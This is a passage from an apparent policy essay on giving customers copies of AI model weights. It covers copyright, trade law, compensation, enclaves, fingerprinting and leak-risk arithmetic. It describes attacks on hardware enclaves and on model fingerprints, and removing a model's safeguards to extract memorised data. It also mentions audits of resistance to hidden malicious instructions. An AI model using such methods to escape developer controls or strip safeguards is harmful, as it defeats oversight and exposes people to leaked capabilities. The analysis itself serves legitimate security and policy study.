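The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce particular lyrics, whereas the London court found that the model before it stored no copies. A British judge could follow the Getty ruling and still hold that a language model that has memorised many lyrics is an infringing copy. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* reads the judgment narrowly, as allowing a developer to import a model trained abroad if its weights don't store the work in question.

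Neither ruling is final. The GEMA decision is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge in the High Court of England and Wales gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question on which she thought reasonable lawyers might differ. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) notes that the answer also matters for other intangible articles, such as software. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

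The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. It found that two versions of the model on German servers had memorised six songs, since short, open-ended prompts were enough to reconstruct much of them. It also held that storing these versions was itself an infringement (Bristows, *GEMA v Suno*). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that Suno must stop keeping the songs as parameters inside the model and stop offering that model in Germany. When JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* was published, the judgment was not yet enforceable and the court had not set the damages.

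Under this reasoning, the CV-screening company is safer using an API than holding a copy of the model. If storing the memorised work is itself infringement, it doesn't matter that the company's tool returns only scores and will never print a song. A company that installs the model on a server in Munich makes a copy there. German law allows an injunction against someone who infringed without knowing it, although damages require at least negligence. With an API, the copy stays on the developer's servers, which may be in another country.

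Under EU law, whether delivering the weights is itself unlawful may depend on how many customers receive them. The right of distribution mainly concerns physical copies, and sending a file over the internet counts as making a work available only if the sender offers it to the public. One named customer may not count as a public, but several hundred might. The developer and the customer both make copies in any case, so showing that the delivery was lawful may not help them much.

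Delivered weights can also make memorised text easier to extract. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that people who remove a model's safeguards can obtain near-copies of training data from its weights. American developers may have a defence in fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, but Nobel and colleagues call it "more … a litigation gamble than a safe harbor". They add that documentation of data sources and methods shows copyright owners whom to sue and for what. Engler wanted this documentation to accompany the model, which gives developers another reason to resist his proposal.

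The supplier can reduce these risks by removing duplicate texts before training, testing for memorised works and promising to compensate the customer if a copyright owner sues. But if a court ordered the supplier to remove a song from copies already delivered, every customer would have to install an update.

Developers could use the German reasoning to their own advantage. Henderson and Lemley imagine a developer that trains its model to memorise a text the developer owns, and then claims copyright in every copy of the weights. If the weights leaked, the developer could enforce that copyright against people who had signed no agreement with it. They think the argument is technically dubious and that no developer would make it, because the developer would be conceding what authors and publishers allege against AI companies. The argument looks more plausible in Munich, where a court has already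 accepted that weights can contain a work.

The EU's highest court has yet to settle the matter. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns the model's answers. A ruling only on answers would affect both API suppliers and model owners, whereas a ruling on works stored in the weights would mainly affect whoever holds the weights.

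### Trade agreements and forced disclosure

A law requiring transfer could also conflict with trade agreements, several of which forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. These agreements do not restrict voluntary licences.

| Agreement | Who is bound | What a government may not demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | The US, Mexico and Canada | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Regulators and courts may demand it for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure |
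| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Japan, Canada, the UK and others, but not the US | Source code of mass-market software | Doesn't cover software for critical infrastructure, and allows governments to require changes to code |

The EU belongs to neither agreement, so neither would stop it from adopting Engler's rule. Its trade agreement with the UK has a similar clause, with exceptions for courts and competition authorities among others. An American developer would be best placed to object if Canada or Mexico adopted the rule, but it would have to persuade the US government to bring the dispute. In 2023 that government withdrew its support for such clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave room for regulating technology companies at home.

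The source code clauses probably don't cover weights. Neither agreement defines source code, but the term ordinarily means the text that programmers write, which doesn't include weights. USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result. A model's weights are arguably used in such a sequence, but the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and a developer could deliver the model object without any of its own source code. The developer might reply that the clause exists to prevent forced technology transfer and that the weights are now worth more than the code. That is a good reason to amend the clause, but a weaker reason to interpret the current text as covering weights.

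The investment chapters of both agreements are a more serious obstacle. They limit governments' power to require a foreign investor, in connection with its investment, to transfer "a particular technology" or "other proprietary knowledge" to someone in the country, and both terms fit model weights well. The limits would matter more to a developer with a local subsidiary or data centre than to one that sells from abroad. Exceptions cover, for instance, remedies against anti-competitive conduct. Both agreements also allow some measures that are necessary to protect health or enforce other laws, but a government relying on this would have to show that the transfer was necessary.

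### Property, compensation and necessity

American developers would probably call compulsory transfer a taking of private property, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide safety data that companies had to give the government. The court held that trade secrets can be property, and that it could be a taking if the government promised confidentiality and then disclosed the data or let rivals rely on it. But no taking occurred if a company submitted its data knowing that others might use it, because it had accepted that condition in exchange for permission to sell.

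Engler's rule also attaches a condition to a sale. A developer that doesn't want to deliver its weights can stay out of hiring, medicine and the other high-risk markets, which makes the rule easier to defend than an order to hand over a model. The defence is weaker than it was in 1984, though. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling ordinary produce, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit for which the government can make people give up their property. A court would have to decide which of the two a hiring tool more closely resembles.

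The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but it allows limits in the public interest. The Court of Justice upheld one such limit in *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive television rights to football matches, and EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news for no more than the technical cost of giving them access, which in Sky's case was nothing. Like the American court in *Monsanto*, the Court gave weight to timing, since Sky had bought its rights after the rule existed. A transfer duty that applied only to future models would therefore be legally safer than one that covered models already trained.

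A broadcaster keeps nearly everything it paid for when others show football extracts of at most 90 seconds, but a developer that hands over a full copy of its model gives up more, particularly if the copy leaks. The fee would therefore have to be much higher than the cost of sending the file, and someone would have to set it if the two sides couldn't agree. Under the American pesticide law, a later applicant could rely on an earlier company's data if it offered compensation, and an arbitrator settled disputes over the amount. An arbitrator could also set the fee for model weights, but would have the harder task of pricing the risk of a leak.

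EU law already requires some companies to share secrets with their customers. Under the Data Act, the maker of a connected product such as a tractor has to give its user the data the product generates, even if that includes trade secrets. The two sides first agree on measures to keep the data confidential. In exceptional cases, the maker can refuse if it shows that it would very probably suffer serious economic damage despite those measures. A transfer law could use the same procedure. But developers of the most valuable models would have a good chance of qualifying for the exception, so the law might mainly cover smaller and older models.

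A European court would also ask whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same result. A general duty to transfer weights is most vulnerable on this point, because the obvious alternatives are cheaper test requests and supervised access. To defend compulsory transfer, a legislator would need evidence that these alternatives leave serious faults undiscovered or uncorrected. It could more easily justify imposing the duty on a supplier that had refused its customers adequate access than on every supplier from the start.

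## Running a locked or marked copy on the customer's machines

A contract lets a developer sue a customer that copies its model, but it can't physically prevent the copying. A developer could instead deliver a locked copy, which the customer can run but not read, or an ordinary copy with a hidden mark that shows who leaked it. Locked copies of leading models went on sale in December 2026, when Amazon began installing closed models in its customers' own data centres.

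### From encrypted file to finished answer

Confidential computing means running a program in a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor keeps the operating system out of that part's memory and disables the usual debugging tools. Engineers call the protected part a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could use one to install a model at a customer's site without sharing the model with the customer. For the CV-screening company, it might work like this:

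1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file. The company can store it and back it up, but can't use it without the key.
2. The company starts a server in protected mode and loads software that the developer has approved.
3. The processor calculates a hash of that software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte. It signs the hash with a secret held in the hardware. This step is called remote attestation.
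4. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the enclave.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them through an encrypted link to the graphics chips, which have a protected mode of their own.
6. The company sends in a CV and gets back a score.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, the model's owner keeps the key in a separate security device, and a server that fails the check never receives it. In theory, software could compute directly on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that method too immature for large models.

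The approved software determines what leaves the enclave. If it has a command for exporting the weights, the encryption doesn't protect them. Short text answers can carry out only a little data. At about 4 bytes per token, 600-token answers to 10 million applications a year add up to 24 gigabytes. Even if every byte could hide part of the weights, extracting a model the size of Kimi K3 (1,560 gigabytes) would take 65 years.

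The protection also has to cover every machine the model runs on. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a single unprotected server or chip defeats it, and that a graphics chip in protected mode restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it.

The lock need not slow the model down much. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, tested the newer B200. They found a loss of about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, but 30% to 40% with standard software. If the CV-screening company spends $150,000 a year on running its model, a 3% loss of throughput costs it about $4,600 more, and a 35% loss about $81,000 more. A small company without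 specialist engineers could easily face the larger bill.

### When the customer owns the building

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. They could then make an unprotected machine pass attestation, including Nvidia's check for its graphics chips. A developer that relied on those checks would send its decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

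The attack requires physical access to the machine and, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers design enclaves to resist malicious software, so commercial services combine them with a cloud company that guards the building. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. He is right in the case of a locked copy, because the customer has the machine in its own building and usually controls the operating system.

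A software update won't fix the problem, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. He proposes instead that organisations sign a certificate for each of their processors, so that a developer can check who manages a machine before trusting it. The check takes a few milliseconds and would work well in a cloud company's data centre. But it assumes that the organisation managing the machine is trustworthy, and here that organisation is the customer.

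Attackers don't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

How much this matters depends on who might want the weights. Whoever leaked Mistral's model apparently had a file they could simply upload. To leak a locked copy, they would have had to attack the hardware, which takes skill and some planning, and they probably wouldn't have bothered. A rival AI developer that bought a licence through a front company would have the skill and a reason to use it.

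According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the think tank RAND recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks for the most dangerous models. An Intel or AMD server in a customer's own machine room does not currently meet that standard. The case for relying on the lock is much stronger when the model is valuable but not especially dangerous and the customer has a reputation to lose.

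### A mark in every copy

Fingerprinting puts a different hidden mark in each customer's copy. If the model turns up on the internet, the developer can use the mark to identify whose copy it was. Fingerprinting is cheaper than a lock and leaves the customer free to read and change the weights, but it only helps after a leak.

The simplest mark is a pattern in the last digits of the weights, where it has almost no effect on the model's answers. It is also easy to destroy, because rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 removes those digits.

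A mark in the model's behaviour is harder to remove by accident. The developer trains each copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. It can then test a suspected copy by asking the question, even if the thief offers the model only through an API. Suppose an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the marked answer to any one question. The chance that it gives the marked answers to ten unrelated questions is 1 in 10³⁰, which is about as strong as the evidence a court would want before blaming a customer.

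Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. The pairs persisted through ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing that many among 300 customers would give each about 80, so a developer could still identify the source of a copy that had lost most of its pairs.

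A thief who deliberately tries to defeat the mark may succeed. Later in 2025, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other colleagues showed that a thief who knows the model is marked and controls how it answers could get past ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. A thief with two customers' copies can also compare them to find where they differ.

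Marks therefore work best against careless people, who account for much of the risk from a recruitment-software company. An employee who knows the company's copy is marked may decide not to share it. But the developer still has to act on what it finds, and neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have sued anyone after the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's watermarked model.

### Releasing altered weights

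A developer could also replace some of the weights with other numbers that produce the same answers. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, tried this on three small open models. In part of each layer, a model takes a list of numbers z, applies a fixed curve f to each, and multiplies the results by weights:

y = Σⱼ Wⱼ × f(zⱼ + bⱼ)

The developer wants to hide W and b. A Taylor series approximates a curve near a chosen point a by adding up powers of the distance from that point. The customer can therefore calculate

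y ≈ Σⱼ Σₙ Θⱼₙ × (zⱼ − aⱼ)ⁿ, where Θⱼₙ = Wⱼ × f⁽ⁿ⁾(aⱼ + bⱼ) / n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the curve's n-th derivative. The developer delivers the numbers Θ and a but keeps W and b.

Wang and colleagues replaced about 1.3 billion of the 8 billion weights in a version of Llama 3. With powers up to the fourth, the model matched the original's average score of 0.440 on four tests but took 4.3 times as long to produce each token. With powers up to the eighth, it took more than ten times as long. They regard the delay as an advantage because a company can try the model on private data without sending the data anywhere, but has to ask for the real weights before using it on a large scale. If the CV-screening company's running costs rose in proportion to the 4.3-fold delay, they would go from $150,000 to about $650,000 a year, more than twice its API bill.

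Wang and colleagues argue that the customer can't recover the original weights. When they tried to rebuild them through further training, the average score of a Mistral model fell from 0.461 to 0.078. But the formula gives reason to doubt their claim. Dividing Θⱼ₁ by Θⱼ₂ cancels Wⱼ, and because the customer knows the curve and the point a, only bⱼ is left unknown. Someone who solved for bⱼ could then calculate Wⱼ, which may be a better attack than further training.

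The scheme lets the customer record the model's intermediate results, which a locked enclave normally prevents. But it gives the customer less freedom to change the model. Wang and colleagues present it as a defence against LoRA, the method the CV-screening company would most likely use for fine-tuning.

More recent designs combine altered weights with an enclave. In *Amulet* (2025), the user's device downloads an encrypted model, decrypts it inside the enclave and disguises the weights there. An ordinary graphics chip then does the heavy calculation with the disguised weights, so the chip needs no protected mode. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives the customer's side fewer combinations of the weights than there are unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit, just as infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 10. The design still uses attestation to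 stop the customer from running other software that might probe the weights. Both designs therefore have the weaknesses of enclaves.

### Claude and OpenAI's models in the customer's data centre

On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres for the first time. They can do this through AWS AI Factories, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

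The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling. AWS installs the chips, storage and networking, which takes three to six months once the site is ready, and then runs the system. The customer's software sends requests to Claude through the same API that AWS uses in its own data centres, but the requests and answers stay in the building. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations.

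A recruitment-software company is probably too small to buy an AI Factory, but a bank that bought one could run the company's CV-screening tool there, so that its applicants' data never left the bank.

The customer owns the building but has very little control over the model. According to AWS, only its staff may operate the system. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), an article from a German technology site, found no information on who owns the delivered weights, and nobody says that the customer can take them away. AWS lets customers manage encryption keys but describes these as protection for the customers' data. Anthropic set security requirements that AWS had to meet, so one of the two companies presumably holds the keys to the weights.

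AWS and Anthropic also decide which models are available in each country and when new ones arrive. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that customers can choose from Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and that Fable is available in a limited number of regions.

| | Ordinary delivered copy | Claude in an AWS AI Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Do CVs stay on site? | Yes | Yes, unless the customer connects outside services |
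| Who runs the machines? | The customer | AWS |
| Who decides on new versions? | The customer | AWS and Anthropic |
| Does it work without the supplier? | Yes | Neither company describes this |
| Can the customer read the weights? | Yes | No sign of it |
| Can the customer fine-tune the model? | By any method | Only if the suppliers offer it |

AWS lists fine-tuning among the general uses of its AI Factories, but that description is older than the Claude offer and doesn't commit AWS to supporting fine-tuning for Claude.

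The system remains linked to one of AWS's ordinary cloud regions for management, and KIberblick found no description of Claude running there without an outside connection. An order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June would therefore probably affect an AI Factory too, so keeping the servers on its own premises would protect a customer from such interruptions less than it might expect.

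Most of the published security promises concern the customer's data. Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that its own staff can't see what the chips are processing, and says that model providers can't access customers' content. KIberblick found no independent check of this promise for the new service, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that an outside party had verified operator restrictions in an earlier version of AWS's system. None of this shows how well the machines would protect the weights from a customer who can physically tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they attacked Intel's and AMD's protection systems, whereas AWS uses its own, Nitro.

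The promise of privacy also means that Anthropic can't search conversations for patterns of abuse the way it does when it hosts the model. Automatic filters could still run inside the customer's building, since they can work without sending reports to anyone. The arrangement thus protects the weights better than an ordinary transfer would, but Anthropic would learn less about misuse than it does through an ordinary API.

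Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' premises since 2025, including in an air-gapped version with no connection to Google. A supplier can't repair or switch off an air-gapped model remotely, though it could issue keys that expire. Mistral licenses some of its commercial models for customers to run themselves, which is much closer to an ordinary transfer.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a service that uses encryption to protect the customer's data instead. Its *Security Model* describes an enclave that hides the customer's prompts and answers from Cohere itself. To verify this, the customer's software checks the enclave's attestation before it sends any data. But the model runs on hosted machines, and the operator can stop it at any time. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk.

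### Inspection tools inside the enclave

A locked copy lets a company keep its CVs in the building and, if the supplier agrees, use a version that doesn't change. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave calculates and signs a hash of the weights, including any fine-tuned addition, when it starts. The company could record that hash with every score and later prove to a regulator which version had ranked an applicant. It would also notice at once if the supplier had substituted another model.

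The lock prevents downstream developers from examining and altering the model, which is the freedom Engler most wanted to give them. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode also disables detailed profiling tools so that nobody can use them to read protected memory.

The developer could approve a testing program and let it run next to the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a program that runs inside an enclave, tests the hidden weights, and issues a signed certificate linking the scores to the hash of those weights. The paper's example is a test of how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input, but the same method could certify that a hiring model treats CVs with and without career breaks alike. The customer would know that the result belonged to the model it was using, without trusting the developer's report.

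Tests that return activations are harder to allow. Suppose each layer passes on 7,168 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each. A CV of 3,000 tokens then produces 43 megabytes of activations from a single layer, compared with about 2.4 kilobytes for the answer. After roughly 36,000 CVs, the company would have taken out as much data as Kimi K3 contains, so a limit on outgoing data loose enough to allow these tests would no longer protect the weights.

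Activations can also reveal weights directly. If a table of weights with 7,168 columns only multiplies its input, anyone who sees 7,168 independent inputs and their outputs can solve for every number in the table. In principle, three CVs would supply enough inputs. A tool should therefore not return both the raw inputs and the raw outputs of such a table.

Useful inspection doesn't need that much. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment on detecting lies, activations from one layer gave nearly all the benefit, and a tool could keep even those activations inside the enclave and return only its conclusion. Karvonen and Marks' correction for bias would also suit this arrangement. The CV-screening company would supply pairs of CVs, and an approved program would calculate and apply the correction, so the company could repair its tool without seeing the weights.

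Fine-tuning could also happen inside the protected environment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, stresses that fine-tuning needs the same protection as ordinary use of the model. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight chips, which hardly matters when fine-tuning on 20,000 old applications. An auditor program could afterwards repeat the developer's safety tests and block the fine-tuned model from starting if it had lost its safeguards. Nobody could enforce this check after an ordinary transfer of the weights.

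These are designs, and no company selling locked copies is known to offer them for a closed model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention fine-tuning and research on a model's internals as possible uses of confidential computing, but their paper does not cover either. The developer would also have to approve every program, because the key goes only to software it has checked. A company investigating an unexpected fault would again need permission for each new experiment, unless the developer approved a broad set of tools in advance.

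## How the benefits and costs can be weighed

A locked copy makes a leak less likely, but it removes some of the freedom to test and repair that makes weights useful to a downstream developer. Choosing between a locked copy, an ordinary copy and supervised access requires comparing benefits and risks that nobody has measured well. Making the comparison with invented numbers can still help, because it shows which quantities affect the result most.

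### The harm that a transfer adds

The marginal risk of a transfer is the harm it adds to what people can already do without it. The term comes up often in the debate about open-weight release. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treats a risk of open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technology and from weights that are already public. For a private transfer, this means asking:

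- Could someone do the same harm with this model through an API?
- Could they do it with other technology, such as a search engine or a much simpler model?
- Could they do it with weights that anyone can already download?

Suppose the CV-screening company's model leaks, and criminals use it to write fake job offers. They could have done this with many models that are free to download, so the leak adds almost nothing to what they can do. It would add a lot if the model could find flaws in banking software that no freely downloadable model can find.

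For a leading model, the added harm depends largely on how soon a model with published weights catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months as of September.

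These figures describe general ability. A published model could match a closed one on average and still be much worse at attacking software, for instance if its developer had filtered material about such attacks out of the training data.

NTIA also warns that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. Ten suppliers could each reason that their own model adds little risk beyond that of the other nine. If all ten delivered their weights, the total risk could be far greater than any of them had estimated.

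NTIA applies the same comparisons to benefits. If the CV-screening company can find a bias by sending test CVs through an API, then finding it with the weights is not a benefit of the transfer. Correcting the bias inside the model might be a benefit, unless the original developer would have done so itself.

### The chance of a leak and the benefit needed to justify it

In the trade secret example, 20 companies each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting the model leak. The chance of at least one leak in three years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If the yearly chance is 0.1% per company, the three-year chance falls to about 6%. These figures are illustrative, since too few leaks are known to estimate a rate.

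Now suppose that 30% of the recipients, or six companies, use the weights to prevent harm that they could not have prevented otherwise. Each prevents harm worth b over the three years. A leak causes harm worth L to the public. (In the formula for the supplier's fee, L stood for the supplier's own lost margin.) The transfer does more good than harm if

6b > 0.45L

so b has to exceed about 7.5% of L. In general, with n recipients, t years, a yearly leak chance p and a share s of recipients that prevent harm, the condition is

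s × n × b > [1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)] × L

A fuller version would add the recipients' own misuse and the harm from safety updates they fail to install to the right-hand side.

The share s matters as much as the security of the files. If it were 5%, roughly the proportion of New York employers whose websites had a bias audit, only one of the 20 companies would prevent any harm, and b would have to exceed 45% of L. The table gives the benefit needed from each helpful company, as a percentage of L:

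| Yearly chance of a leak per company | 5% of recipients prevent harm | 30% prevent harm | 60% prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Readers can also use the table to judge a locked copy. If a lock reduced the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%, a transfer that only just broke even without the lock would still be worthwhile after losing 85% of its benefit.

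A transfer that looks worthwhile in this calculation may not be justified if supervised access is an alternative. If supervised access would let the six companies prevent four fifths of the same harm, only the remaining fifth counts towards b, and the full benefit has to be five times as large as it otherwise would to justify handing over the weights.

As the number of recipients grows, each successful one needs to prevent less harm to justify the transfers, because a second leak adds little once the model is public, while every new recipient may still do some good. A single recipient with a 30% chance of preventing harm would have to prevent harm worth 9.9% of L. If there are 300 recipients and 90 of them prevent harm, each of the 90 would have to prevent harm worth only 1.1% of L. But with 300 recipients a leak is almost certain, so a supplier should deliver on that scale only if it could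 accept the weights being published.

### A small medical model and a frontier model

Özcan and colleagues warn against judging all open-weight models as one class, since some of the most downloaded ones are about 400 times larger than others. The same caution applies to models transferred privately.

Take a small model that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Much of what it knows is in published reference works, and criminals have little use for it. Suppose a leak would cause €1 million of harm, mostly because the model has memorised some patient records. For a frontier model that is very good at attacking software, suppose the figure is €5 billion. Each helpful recipient would then have to prevent this much harm:

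| | Small medical model | Frontier model with strong cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a leak | €1 million | €5 billion |
| Benefit needed at a 1% yearly chance | €75,000 | €380 million |
| Benefit needed at a 0.1% yearly chance | €9,700 | €49 million |
| Benefit needed at 1%, if only one recipient in 20 helps | €450,000 | €2.3 billion |

A company could easily prevent €75,000 of harm by finding one drug combination that the medical model misses. Even the €450,000 in the last row is plausible for a product that many hospitals use. The transfer looks sensible under most assumptions, provided the companies couldn't have found the fault through an API.

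A recruitment-software company seems very unlikely to prevent €380 million of harm by inspecting a frontier model, and it probably doesn't need such a model to rank applicants. A security company that repairs widely used software might come closer to that figure, but mostly by using the model, which it can do through an API.

The three-month lag greatly reduces the expected harm in the frontier case. Suppose attackers could do €5 billion of harm with a full three-month lead, and that after three months anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Then only a leak in the first three months adds harm. With 20 recipients, the chance of such a leak is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, and on average half the lead remains when it happens. The benefit needed from each helpful company falls to about €20 million. If the supplier delivered the model three months after first selling access to it, the added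 harm would be close to zero.

Suppliers can therefore take the precaution of delivering an older model, and the CV-screening company would lose little by using one. But if the supplier keeps sending customers each new model on the day of release, a leak at any time gives attackers a new lead over published models, and most of the benefit disappears. The calculation also assumes that published models catch up in the ability that makes the model dangerous, but the general scores are not enough to establish this.

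The larger disagreement is about L. The €5 billion could be the average of a 10% chance that a leak costs €50 billion and a 90% chance that it costs almost nothing. Someone who leaves out the 10% chance as speculative will approve a transfer they would otherwise refuse.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, takes the first side. It argues that risk includes confidence in the estimate as well as probability and consequence, and that governments should restrict open models only on evidence that meets a minimum confidence level. Otherwise, it argues, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or adapt.

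One difficulty with this standard is that, as NTIA points out, the evidence for a restriction may arise only after someone has released the dangerous model, and by then nobody can recall the weights. A supplier that waits six months can still deliver the model, but it can't reverse a delivery that turns out badly.

The commentary is also about laws that forbid publication, whereas a supplier that chooses not to sell its weights doesn't have to prove anything. If governments need solid evidence before they restrict a developer, they should also need it before they force one to hand over a model. The evidence that downstream developers would use the weights to prevent harm is at least as weak as the evidence on leaks.

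### What the independence assumption hides

The 45% assumes that one company's leak has nothing to do with another's. That could be wrong in either direction.

Suppose all 20 companies run the same server software, and the only danger is a flaw that would expose all 20 copies at once. If the chance of this is 1% per year, each company still has a 1% yearly chance of a leak. But the chance of any leak over three years is only 3%, because either every copy leaks or none does. The formula overstates the risk to the extent that leaks have common causes.

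Determined thieves have the opposite effect, because a thief who fails at one company can try the next. The supplier's security is therefore about as good as its weakest customer's. More valuable models also attract more capable thieves. A 1% yearly chance of theft per company may be an overestimate for the medical model, which hardly anyone wants to steal, but a large underestimate for a frontier model that several intelligence agencies want. At 10% a year per company, a leak within three years is practically certain. The formula lets p and L vary separately, but in practice they probably rise together.

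Useful companies may also be more careful, since a company that tests its product thoroughly probably keeps track of who can copy its files. If the supplier could identify the six useful companies in advance and deliver only to them, the chance of a leak would fall from 45% to 16.5%, and b would have to exceed only 2.8% of L. If each of those six also had only a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak, b would have to exceed only 0.3% of L. Choosing the recipients well therefore matters more than almost anything else the supplier can do.

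The benefits need not be independent either. A company that finds a fault in the shared model and keeps quiet protects only its own customers, but if it has to report the fault to the supplier, the other 19 companies can correct it too. If all 20 products become safer by the same amount b, the break-even point falls from 7.5% to 2.3% of L. A reporting clause in the contract could achieve this without increasing the number of copies.

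### When only the downstream developer has duties

The discussion so far has assumed that the original developer does the same safety work whatever the rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when that work can change. In the model, an original developer brings a product to some level of safety, and a downstream developer can then raise that level further. Each pays for its own work, and the cost grows with the square of the improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

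Call the original developer's contribution g and the final level of safety S. In Laufer and colleagues' simplest example, all the costs and prices equal 1. If the companies also share the revenue equally, their profits are

Original developer: S/2 − g²

Downstream developer: S/2 − (S − g)²

Without any rules, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now a regulator requires only the downstream developer to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the current level. The original developer knows that the downstream developer will have to reach 0.49 even with no help, so it contributes nothing, saves its costs and still gets half the revenue. The downstream developer does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product's safety level falls to 0.49.

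With these numbers, the results under different minimum levels are:

| Minimum safety level | Original developer contributes | Final safety | Original developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the downstream developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the downstream developer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for the original developer, 1 for the downstream developer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

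The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers the product's safety, by as much as a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. A minimum can't reduce safety if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached without it, though one that is too high may lead them to abandon the product.

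The last row of the table shows the more hopeful result. Both companies would earn more if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so, because each would profit from doing a little less once the other had committed. Setting minimum levels for both companies solves this problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

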